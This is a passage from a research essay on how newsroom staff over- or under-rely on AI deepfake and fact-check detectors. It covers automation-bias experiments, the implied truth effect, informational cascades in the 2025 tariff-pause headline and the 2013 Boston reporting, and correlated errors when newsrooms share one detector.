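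This looks like over-reliance, since the flags had a clear effect only when they were wrong. But participants may already have disbelieved most of the false headlines, so correct flags could change little. Human fact-checks also left belief in false headlines largely unchanged. They improved discernment, the gap between belief in true and false headlines, by 18 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in the true ones. The 12.75-point fall means that a wrong AI flag changed only about one answer in eight.

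The human fact-checks were more useful than ChatGPT's because ChatGPT gave no clear answer on most of the true headlines. The comparison therefore does not prove that people distrust AI in particular. A fairer test would show people the same text and vary only whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

### Fact-checkers with too much faith in themselves

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) provides the best evidence that people give AI too little weight. In its experiment, 1,501 online participants each checked 30 statements from a database of claims that annotators had written from Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's calibrated estimate of the chance that each statement was true. GPT-4o, then a leading model, had no internet access, but participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

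Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%. But participants did much better than the AI on some statements and much worse on others, so they were not just copying its answers. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, it was no better than guessing, while participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, participants would have done better to follow it.

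There are two possible reasons for overruling a tool too often. People may underestimate the tool, or they may overestimate their own evidence. A formula for combining the two shows the difference:

odds that a claim is false = (odds from the AI)ᵃ × (strength of one's own evidence)ᵇ

Someone who weighs both the AI's estimate and their own evidence correctly has a = b = 1. Suppose the AI puts the chance that a claim is false at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. A checker then finds evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if the claim is true, which gives it a strength of 1/4. The correct odds are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, or a 69% chance that the claim is false, so the checker should accept the flag. If the checker is overconfident and b is 2, the odds fall to 9 × 1/16 = 0.56, or a 36% chance. The checker then rejects the flag, even though they gave the AI's estimate the right weight.

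Agarwal and colleagues found that participants responded appropriately to the AI but were far too sure of their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Earlier researchers had instead blamed a lack of confidence in the AI. The finding means that telling newsroom staff how accurate a detector is might not solve the problem, because someone who thinks a quick look at a video is nearly conclusive could believe the accuracy figure and still overrule the flag.

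The same participants also did less work when the AI's rating was confident. They searched less and spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. People who worry about automation bias predict this kind of behaviour.

Some of that reduction in effort was sensible, since another check is less useful when an error is already unlikely. Agarwal and colleagues found that it made participants' own evidence only slightly less reliable. The loss could be larger in a breaking story. Somebody has usually written down the information needed to check a Wikipedia statement, but a phone call that a producer skips may be the only source of evidence about a new video.

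Participants still gained from seeing the AI's estimates. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that people would be right 67.3% of the time without the estimates. They predicted 75.1% accuracy if the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest after seeing its estimates. A second experiment tested five such policies, and all the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

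The more accurate the AI is, the more accuracy people lose by under-weighting its assessments. The economists estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. Under the best policy, people would still decide a substantial share of the cases, but the results would be only negligibly better than if the AI decided every case. That estimate applies to facts that were on record long before the model saw the question, so it is weaker evidence about a video filmed ten minutes ago.

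### Rejected accusations

A flag on a video can also amount to an accusation, because it suggests that whoever supplied the video is lying. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, studied how 373 people responded when an AI made such accusations directly. Each participant read ten personal accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, half of which contained lies. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector on a scale from "deceptive" to "truthful", with the most confident verdicts at the ends. The researchers had invented two detectors, one right 89% of the time and the other 54%, and assigned one to each of two groups of participants.

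On a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true), participants adjusted the AI tool's accusations of lying by an average of 19 points towards "truthful", but adjusted its "truthful" verdicts by only 5 points in the other direction. The higher the confidence of an accusation, the further participants' answers were from the tool's score.

Users' changes made the accurate detector much less useful. Loconte and colleagues measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen true account would get a higher score than a randomly chosen lie, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This chance was 0.90 for the accurate detector alone and 0.76 for its users. For the poor detector, it was 0.54 alone and 0.57 for its users, a difference that was not statistically significant.

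Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its verdicts, which fits the overconfidence that Agarwal and colleagues found. People also tend to assume that others are honest, and may want strong reasons before calling someone a liar.

The claim that confidence itself put people off is less well supported. Suppose someone always answers halfway between the AI's verdict and 64, a mild leaning towards "truthful". If the AI's verdict is 40, they answer 52, a move of 12 points. If it is 4, they answer 34, a move of 30 points. They have given both accusations the same weight, but seem to reject the more confident one more strongly. Most of the study's averages are consistent with a simple habit like this. The lower scores for users of the accurate detector are better evidence of under-reliance, because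 they do not depend on how far people moved the slider.

Those averages also give a rough idea of how much weight participants put on each detector. When the accurate detector's verdict changed from "deceptive" to "truthful", their answers moved about 60% as far. With the poor detector, they moved about 40% as far. The calculation assumes that people could spot almost no lies themselves, as most research on lie detection finds. On that assumption, 60% was too little weight for a detector that was right 89% of the time, and 40% was far too much for one that was barely better than chance.

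Nothing was at stake in this experiment, for the participants or for the people they judged. Participants also had to see every verdict, whereas journalists usually decide whether to open a detector. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes an earlier lie-detection study by von Schenk and colleagues in which only a minority chose to use the AI when it was available, but those who did almost always followed it. Journalists who turn to a detector because they can't reach anyone by phone may be just as likely to follow its verdict.

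People who choose to see an AI tool's verdict do not always accept it. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, people who chose to open ChatGPT's answers were 29 points more likely than those who did not to believe false headlines that it had correctly marked as false. The answers probably did not cause this difference. People may have been more inclined to check headlines they already found plausible.

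### Weight, effort and agreement

The findings that people obey flags and that they discount them can both be true, because the experiments measured different things: agreement (how often a person's final decision matches the flag), weight (how far the flag moves the person's judgement), and effort (how much the person still checks after seeing the flag).

Agreement with the tool is the easiest response to count, but it is also the easiest to misread because it includes items people would have rejected anyway. Suppose a tool flags 100 items. A suspicious editor doubts 60 of them before seeing the flags and rejects 70 afterward. A trusting colleague doubts 20 beforehand and rejects 50 afterward. The suspicious editor agrees with more flags, but the flags changed 10 of that editor's decisions and 30 of the colleague's. We can't tell who was more influenced without their initial judgments, which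 Groh and colleagues collected and Zhou and colleagues did not.

People's first impressions of an item also affect how they respond to a flag. When the flag matches that impression, they can take it as confirmation and stop checking, as a few of the journalists in the role-play may have done. When it contradicts the impression, an overconfident person is likely to overrule it. The same person can therefore seem to defer to the tool on one item and resist it on the next, even though their opinion of it hasn't changed.

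How much weight a person should give a flag depends on whether the flag is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. People who follow every flag avoid under-reliance but, like people who ignore every flag, have none of this ability.

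None of the experiments above measured all of this with journalists and real footage. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged audiovisual deepfakes twice, with feedback in between, and many errors persisted after the feedback. The study did not test AI assistance, and it concludes that only controlled experiments can show whether a detector's output helps. Those experiments would have to record reliance and response bias as well as accuracy.

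Until then, the results from Agarwal and colleagues show most clearly that the two problems can occur together. Their participants searched less because the AI was confident, then gave too much weight to the little they had found. A producer who sees the flag on the fuel depot video could likewise decide not to ring the fire service, then run the video anyway because the depot looks right.

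## How people respond when an AI tool flags nothing

Suppose instead that the fuel depot video is fake and the detector flags nothing. After a wrong flag, the producer at least knows which item to check again, and the person who filmed a genuine video may well complain if the newsroom calls it fake. An unflagged fake looks like every other unflagged item. If nobody outside the newsroom exposes it, the newsroom never records the error, and the staff have no reason to trust the detector less.

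Rechecking every unflagged item is rarely realistic. If 5% of 1,000 items are fake, the detector in the earlier example, which catches 85% of fakes, flags about 138 items and leaves about 862 unflagged, of which 7 or 8 are fake. At five minutes an item, checking the flagged items takes about 11 hours. Checking the unflagged items takes about 72 hours, and only about one in 115 of them is fake.

Checking unflagged items less is sensible, but people may stop looking altogether, or take "not flagged" to mean "checked and genuine". Even people who do look may miss a fake because they so rarely see one.

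### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) presents the best-known evidence that people stop looking. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, with each flight lasting just over eight minutes. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with their aircraft's symbol. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. The gauge returned to normal after ten seconds even if the student didn't react, so a student who missed the event couldn't discover it by checking later.

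Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
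| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid were more than 13 times as likely as those without it to miss an event that the aid had not announced. The 1999 article's abstract says that the students without the aid did better, which is true of the six events the aid did not announce, but the students with the aid did better over all 100 events. A newsroom that judged a detector by overall accuracy could therefore be right to adopt it and never notice that its staff had stopped catching what the detector missed.

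The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44). But they reported this after the flights, so some may have been explaining their own lapses.

The researchers recorded button presses but not eye movements, so some students may have glanced at a gauge without taking in what it showed. Agarwal and colleagues found more direct evidence of reduced effort. Their participants spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident about it.

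In a second experiment, 144 students did a similar task with the aid, either alone or in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce, and having a partner made no significant difference. Students who were taught beforehand about omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong instructions than students with the normal training (2.59 against 3.84), but did not miss significantly fewer unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages did not help with these events either, which is unsurprising because the word appeared only when the aid gave a message.

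The result for pairs is weaker evidence against using a second checker than it seems. The partner had to solve multiplication problems throughout the flight, so the experiment does not show what a colleague with nothing else to do would have caught.

### When "not flagged" is taken to mean "genuine"

An overseer may also go on looking but give the lack of a flag too much weight. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied this with warnings on news headlines. They argued that some increase in belief is perfectly rational. In a simplified version of their model, where no true headline gets a warning:

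chance that an unlabelled headline is true = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Here p is the chance that the headline is true before the reader considers the labels, and q is the share of false headlines that get a warning. If both are 50%, a headline without a warning has a 67% chance of being true.

An editor who overestimates the share of fakes a detector catches will trust unflagged items too much. The average visual detector in Yu and colleagues' test catches only 28% of fakes, so when half the items are fake, an item it does not flag has a 45% chance of being fake. An editor who assumed that it caught 90% would put that chance at 10%.

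In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered belief in the headlines that carried it by 0.032. Belief in headlines without a warning rose by 0.011, compared with belief in the same headlines in a group that saw no warnings. The increase was about the same for true and false headlines. When the researchers asked some of the participants what the lack of a warning meant, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified the headline.

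The effect was larger in the second experiment, which used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people whether they would share each headline. They were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when there were no stamps, and 36.2% of unstamped false headlines when most of the other false headlines had stamps. The researchers had told them that an unstamped headline might not have been checked.

More recent experiments have tested labels on AI-generated images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and EU. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. Compared with people who saw no labels, those who saw "AI-Generated" labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI images but more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall,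 they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (a d′ of 0.41 against 0.47).

This result should worry a news desk most, because those human-made images correctly carried no label. The images were photographs, and people seem to have taken that as support for the claims beside them. An editor makes the same mistake by accepting a new caption on old war footage because a detector found no AI in it.

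The study is less informative about AI images that should have had a label but didn't. Participants who saw some AI images with their labels missing were worse at rejecting false claims than a group that saw every AI image labelled. This shows that people lose the benefit of the warning, but not that they would have done better if no image had been labelled.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether labelling some AI images changes belief in unlabelled ones. They asked 877 people in Germany whether the events in 12 Instagram-style posts had really happened. Six of the images were AI-generated or AI-altered, and two groups saw labels on three of those six. Labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019. The increase was 0.024 for genuine photographs and a statistically insignificant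 0.011 for AI images. Most of the increase may therefore have been harmless, since it made people more likely to believe real photographs.

Other results are mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 respondents, found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. Its explanation is that labels made people assume unlabelled images were authentic but also made them more suspicious of images in general, and the two effects cancelled out.

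On this evidence, the implied truth effect is small among the public and may not always appear. It could well be larger for an overseer. Someone scrolling through social media can only guess whether anyone has checked an unlabelled picture, while a producer who has just uploaded a video to a detector knows that the detector has checked it. But the producer doesn't know what the check covered or how many fakes the detector misses, and can't learn either from a blank result.

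### Why people miss rare fakes

An overseer who looks and gives the AI tool the right weight can still miss a fake because fakes are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools such as hammers. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

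Later studies using X-ray images of luggage found that the rarity of weapons mainly changes response bias. People who rarely find a weapon become more likely to answer "nothing there", though they can still tell weapons from harmless objects such as hairdryers. Newly trained airport screeners showed the same effect. Airports try to counter it by mixing images of fictional weapons in with those of real bags.

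Some of these misses are slips that people notice at once. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back a hasty answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied that it persisted with more difficult images such as luggage scans. An editor can usually change a decision before the bulletin, which should help with slips but not with a fake that the editor never noticed.

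A detector adds to the problem by removing the obvious fakes, which makes fakes rarer among the items that remain. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items are fake and that people miss fakes at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found in searches for tools. Without a detector, a desk that checks everything misses about 16 fakes. The example detector leaves 15 fakes among 825 unflagged items, or just under 2%. If the desk rejects every flagged fake and still checks the unflagged items, it might miss 30% of those 15, or between four and five. If it stops checking unflagged items, it misses all 15, almost as many as it would without the detector.

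Findings about searching for hammers apply only roughly to searching for synthetic video, but the calculation suggests that most of the detector's benefit depends on someone still looking at the items it does not flag.

### What people can catch without a flag

How much a person would catch depends on the material. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, published in February 2026, Chen and Goh had 195 young adults each judge four short videos of public figures, two of them deepfakes. The participants correctly identified 79% of the genuine videos and 72% of the deepfakes, but were equally confident about both.

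Participants who looked for irregularities in a person's appearance judged 84% of the deepfakes correctly, compared with 48% for those who relied on production quality. A producer could not look for such irregularities in the fuel depot video if it shows only flames and smoke.

In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, 110 people judged 80 videos, half of them fake, from two research collections. They were right 63.3% of the time on one collection and 59.5% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. When they judged the same videos again after feedback, accuracy rose to about 68% on both collections, because they missed fewer fakes while their false alarms stayed the same. That is a modest result for people who had already been told every answer, and they would presumably gain less on videos they had never seen. They also overestimated their own accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

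People may have done better in the February study because they knew the public figures and could judge whether the words were in character. An editor who covers a politician every week has the same advantage, but nobody has it with a clip from an unknown bystander.

Training can help people recognise deepfake images. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved recognition by up to 13 percentage points without making people more suspicious of real images. General suspicion is much less useful. When Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image, many thought that even the real photograph was synthetic.

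The two video studies probably overestimate what an overseer would catch after a detector has flagged nothing. Their participants knew they were looking for fakes, and half the videos were fake. On a news desk, fakes are usually rarer, and the detector's clean result gives the editor a reason to relax. An overseer can probably contribute more by checking what a detector cannot, such as whether the shrubs in a clip match the season, than by searching the same pixels.

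### "No evidence of AI found" or a green tick

When neither of two detectors with identical error rates flags an item, one might display "no evidence of AI found" and the other a green tick. Both messages carry the same evidence, so any difference in results must come from how people respond to them.

Suppose a desk runs 1,000 items, 200 of them fake, through either tool, and both perform like the example detector. Each leaves 750 items unflagged, of which 30 (4%) are fake. Suppose also that editors recheck 60% of the unflagged items after the written message but only 20% after the tick, and that they catch half of the fakes among the items they recheck. With the written message, they catch 9 of the 30 fakes and publish 21, compared with 3 caught and 27 published with the tick.

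The editors using the first tool have to make 300 more checks to catch six more fakes. A second look cuts the chance of error from 4% to about 2%, so under the stopping rule it is worthwhile only if an error would do more than 50 times as much harm as the delay. A routine picture of a football crowd would not meet that condition, but a clip that seems to show a war crime easily could. The tick is dangerous because an editor may treat both items as finished without considering how much harm an error would do.

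The percentages of second looks are invented, and none of the experiments above compared these two messages. There is some evidence about ticks in general. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) found that labels with provenance data made news images seem more credible in a sample of 6,114 people in the US, UK and Norway. A tick is therefore likely to increase trust, whether or not the tool has established anything that justifies it.

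But a mark of approval can make people more careful about items that lack one. Pennycook and colleagues showed one group of participants "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines and "FALSE" stamps on most of the false ones, so participants could see that an unstamped headline had not been checked. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, with people less willing to share an unstamped headline than if there had been no stamps at all.

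A newsroom tool could copy this by showing a tick only for positive evidence, such as an intact signed record from a camera, and "not established" for everything else. Neither a detector's failure to find AI nor the absence of a watermark would be enough for a tick. When the tool did show a tick, it would need to state that the tick does not cover the caption.

### Whether the fear of publishing a fake keeps people alert

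Journalists could object that students with a joystick had nothing to lose, unlike a producer who may lose a job for broadcasting a fake. Stakes do seem to affect how carefully people check. The journalists in the "Dungeons & Deepfakes" role-play were more thorough when a video could have a large social or political impact.

Studies of pilots give the objection only limited support. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of which group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. If the second explanation is right, a newsroom cannot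 produce the same care by threatening its staff.

The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there. An editor who sincerely reports checking an unflagged video may be wrong, so a record of the checks is better evidence than the editor's memory.

Experienced pilots can also act against their own standards. *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, though they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The finding does not fully answer the objection, because this was a commission error and nobody's life was at risk in the simulator.

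Bloomberg's Speed Desk and the agencies that carried the SalamPix pictures had a great deal to lose, yet they published without a proper check. They were not misled by a detector that flagged nothing, but they show that high stakes do not guarantee a second look. The journalists believed the material came from a source they could trust, so they had no particular reason to worry about it. A detector that flags nothing can reassure a producer in the same way, while rival channels already showing the video give the producer a visible reason to hurry.

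## Herding among newsrooms and shared tools

Three rival channels are already showing the fuel depot video, but this may be weaker evidence that it is genuine than the producer assumes, because the three newsrooms may not have checked it independently. Two of them may have shown it only because the third did. All three may have taken it from the same agency, or checked it with the same detector, which may miss this kind of fake.

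Only the channels that followed another channel's decision to run the video were herding, but viewers could not distinguish them from channels that used the same agency or detector as their rivals. If they had never seen their rivals' broadcasts, the herding channels would probably not have run the video, while the others would have run it anyway.

### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people can copy one another's mistakes. In an informational cascade, a person's best choice is to copy the earlier decisions they have seen, regardless of their own information.

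Their model applies to newsrooms with little change. Suppose a report is as likely to be true as false, and outlets decide in turn whether to publish or reject it. Each outlet has its own evidence, which is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier outlets decided but not their evidence.

The first outlet has only its own evidence, so it follows that. The second can infer the first outlet's evidence from that decision. If the second outlet's own evidence agrees, it makes the same decision. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it tosses a coin.

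Suppose the first two outlets publish, but the third has evidence that the report is false. This evidence cancels the first outlet's, so the third outlet has only the second's decision left to weigh. The second outlet would have published 85% of the time if the report were true (0.70 plus half of 0.30) and 65% of the time if it were false (0.30 plus half of 0.70). The odds that the report is true are therefore 85 to 65, or a 57% chance, so the third outlet publishes despite its own evidence.

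The fourth outlet learns nothing from the third's decision to publish, because the third would have published regardless of its own evidence. The fourth is therefore in the same position and also publishes, as does every later outlet. If the first two outlets both reject the report, every later outlet rejects it too. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third relies on its own evidence, as the first did.

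When the report is false, the first two outlets both publish it 19.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.65) and both reject it 59.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.85). Otherwise the process restarts with the next two. The share of cascades that end up wrong is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. For evidence that is right with probability p, the formula is:

chance of a wrong cascade = (2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

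The error rate of a cascade is only slightly better than the 30% error rate of one outlet working alone, because a cascade wastes most of the available evidence. If eleven outlets showed one another their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 8% of the time. In 54% of wrong cascades, the second of the two outlets that started the cascade had correct evidence and abandoned it on a coin toss.

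A producer who understood this would be no more confident after ten outlets had published than after the first two. In both cases, the chance that the report is true is 75%. If each of the ten had decided on its own evidence alone, the chance would be above 99.9%.

Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a small amount of new public information can end it. Conformity for other reasons can be harder to end. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which managers imitate one another to protect their reputations. Similarly, an editor may keep a story up after doubts appear if they expect less blame for an error that everyone else made.

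Unlike the outlets in the model, real newsrooms can wait, and they can often see what a rival's report was based on because many reports name a source.

### The tariff-pause headline

On April 7, 2025, a false headline claimed that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. Share prices had been falling since Trump announced the tariffs on April 2. The timeline below combines Czopek's *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (2025) with CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025).

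| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | Hassett, asked about a pause on Fox News, replies that the president will decide |
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, a small X account, posts the headline |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with about 850,000 followers, repeats it |
| 10:15 | A CNBC anchor reads it on air, and an on-screen banner follows within minutes |
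| 10:19 | Reuters sends an alert that cites CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports the White House's denial |
| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws its alert |

The value of the stock market swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to figures in NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025). Reuters was too late to have caused that swing, and CNBC's broadcast can explain only the last few minutes of it.

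Much of what happened looks like a cascade in which Reuters relied on CNBC, whose anchors had seen prices jump and searched their screens for a reason. One of them said "I think we can go with this headline", and a colleague quickly added that they were still trying to find its source. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* reports that an employee then put the headline on the banner, mistakenly believing that somebody had confirmed it. AP's editors made a similar mistake when they misread "vetted" before the Poland alert.

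The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told The Wall Street Journal that they had seen the headline in another X post and judged it credible "given the market movement", as Czopek recounts. But prices were probably rising because traders had seen the same headline, so the rise was weak evidence for the report, even though it looked like the judgement of thousands of well-informed people. NBC News notes that many investors use software that trades on headlines automatically.

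The first few minutes may have a different explanation. Prices started to climb two minutes before the earliest X post that reporters have found, and Hammer Capital said that trading desks were already passing the headline around. If so, traders and X accounts may have had a common source, but nobody has identified one. Hammer Capital also claimed to have seen the news on Reuters, but the Reuters headline it pointed to appeared nine minutes after its own post. A screenshot of a supposed Goldman Sachs note with the headline also circulated, but the bank found no evidence that the note was authentic.

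In the strict sense, an outlet joins a cascade only if it sets aside its own evidence to follow others. CNBC came closest to doing this, because its anchors had looked for a source and found none. Reuters openly followed CNBC, but there is no sign that it had contrary evidence to set aside. Both could have found such evidence in the recording of Hassett's interview. ForexLive, a market news site, resisted, warning at 10:14 that the headline's source was unclear.

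The White House's denial ended the episode quickly, as the model predicts, although Reuters did not formally withdraw its alert until more than two hours after issuing it. On April 9, Trump announced that he would delay some tariffs by 90 days for all countries except China. The headline was still false, because Hassett had not said what it attributed to him. But the announcement suggests the recording was better evidence than a White House denial.

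### Boston, April 2013

On April 17, 2013, two days after the Boston Marathon bombing, several news organisations reported an arrest that had not happened. *Conflicting Reports on Alleged Boston Suspect Flood Social Media* (Shalby, 2013) lists AP first, with a tweet at 1:42 p.m. that an arrest was imminent. Ten minutes later, the Boston Globe tweeted that police had made an arrest, and CNN soon said that law enforcement sources had confirmed it. Boston police denied the reports at 2:33 p.m.

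Shalby thought the main problem was that outlets had cited one another or unnamed sources. The uncertain order of events makes it harder to establish which outlets followed others. Business Insider's *FBI Shreds The Media Over Unverified Boston Marathon Reports* says CNN was first and the others echoed it.

A common source, or a rumour that several officials had heard, seems a better explanation than a cascade. AP's report relied on an anonymous law enforcement official, according to its correction the next day (AP, 2013). The Press Herald reported that the official at first stood by the claim after the federal denial, but by nightfall could not explain it. Mediaite's *Ruh-Roh* quotes CNN's defence that it had "three credible sources on both local and federal levels". If all three had heard the same mistaken report, they were little better as evidence than one source. One suggestion at the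 time was that somebody had confused "custody" with "arrest".

Before the police denial, NBC, CBS, NPR and Reuters also reported that there had been no arrest. In a cascade, they would have ignored their own sources and followed AP and CNN. Some herding is still possible, because an editor who has just seen AP's alert may ask fewer questions of a source who agrees with it.

The misidentification of Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student who had been missing for a month, did more harm. The FBI published photographs of two suspects on the afternoon of April 18, and within hours a former classmate tweeted that Tripathi resembled one of them. Reddit users took up the idea. At 2:43 the next morning, a Twitter user wrote that Boston police had identified the suspects as "Mike Mulugeta" and Sunil Tripathi. A second user soon attributed the names to police radio traffic, which the public can listen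 to on scanners.

*Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) found that tweets spreading the false claim rose from 40 to 4,690 per ten minutes between 2:40 and 3:00. In total, 22,819 tweets spread the claim and 4,485 corrected it. The FBI named the real suspects about four hours after the first tweet about the police. Tripathi had died weeks before the bombing, but nobody found his body until April 23.

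This looked to many journalists like confirmation from two independent sources. If police had named a man whom Reddit users had separately picked out from a photograph, it would have been a remarkable coincidence unless he was involved. New Statesman (2013) collected journalists' tweets from that night, including one in which a BuzzFeed reporter wrote that Reddit "was right about the missing Brown student per the police scanner".

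But police never mentioned Tripathi on the scanner. CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) explains that an officer mentioned the name Mulugeta in an unrelated context and spelled it out, beginning "M as in Mike". A minute before posting both names, the user who spread them had praised people online for trying to be right rather than first. According to International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners*, that user had been following the rumours about Tripathi, so the supposed confirmation probably came from the rumour itself.

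Most people who repeated the claim made a common-source error. They had no evidence of their own to set aside and relied directly or indirectly on the tweets about the police. Some newsrooms tried to check before publishing, but their calls also caused harm. Journalists from AP, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters phoned the family through the night, and Tripathi's sister had 58 missed calls between 3 and 4 a.m.

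The New York Post misidentified a high school student as a suspect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Boston bombing* says he went to a police station to clear his name after seeing his picture on television and across social media. One newspaper's mistake is not herding, though broadcasters and social media users who repeated it may have been herding.

### How fast and how much outlets copy

In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) measured how common copying is in ordinary news. They collected everything that 86 French news organisations published online in 2013, along with Reuters' French dispatches, for a total of about 2.5 million documents. They used software to group about a third of the documents into 25,215 news stories and identify who published each one first.

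A second outlet followed after 169 minutes on average, but in half of the stories it took less than 22 minutes, in a quarter less than 243 seconds and in a tenth less than six seconds. When a news agency was first, half of the gaps were under about 11 minutes. Some websites posted agency copy automatically, so nobody there decided whether to trust each item.

About 85% of the stories came from information in the public domain, such as a government or police announcement, so two newsrooms that published seconds apart may have received the same press release without either copying the other.

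The wording is better evidence. Only 32.6% of the text in these stories was original, so on average each original passage appeared three times. Faster articles also contained less original text, about 26% in the fastest twentieth and 40% in the slowest. But most of the shared text seems to have come from news agencies. On average, 61% of a document's text had already appeared in another organisation's coverage of the story, and this fell to 16% when the researchers left out agency copy. The 16% is a minimum because the software could not detect rewording.

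French outlets therefore seem to agree largely because they subscribe to the same agencies, and less because they copy rivals. Readers can rarely tell when an outlet has copied a rival, since only 3.4% of documents named the competitor they had copied. A producer who finds the fuel depot story on six websites may be looking at one agency report and have no easy way to know.

In a quarter of the stories Cagé and colleagues studied, a checker would have had at most about four minutes, and often far less, to catch any error before a second outlet published. The study measured copying, not errors, so it doesn't establish how often false reports spread this way.

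### Five newsrooms and one detector

Newsrooms that never look at one another's work can still make the same mistake if they use the same detector. Suppose five newsrooms each check a fake video with a detector that misses 15% of fakes. If the five detectors err independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.15⁵, or less than 1 in 10,000. If the newsrooms share one detector and give it the same file, the chance is 15%.

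Five products from different companies may fall somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of fakes are a new type that none of the five can detect, and each detector independently misses enough of the remaining fakes to bring its total miss rate to 15%.

| Detectors | Fakes that each newsroom misses | Fakes that all five miss |
|---|---|---|
| Five with independent errors | 15% | 0.008% |
| Five with a common blind spot | 15% | 10% |
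| One shared by all | 15% | 15% |

Each newsroom has the same error rate in every row, so it could not tell from its own records which situation it was in. With independent errors, there is a 99.95% chance that at least one of the other four detectors flags a fake that one newsroom misses, but with one shared detector that chance is zero.

False alarms work the same way. If the shared detector wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos and every newsroom follows its result, all five bulletins omit one genuine video in ten. With independent detectors, all five would omit one in 100,000.

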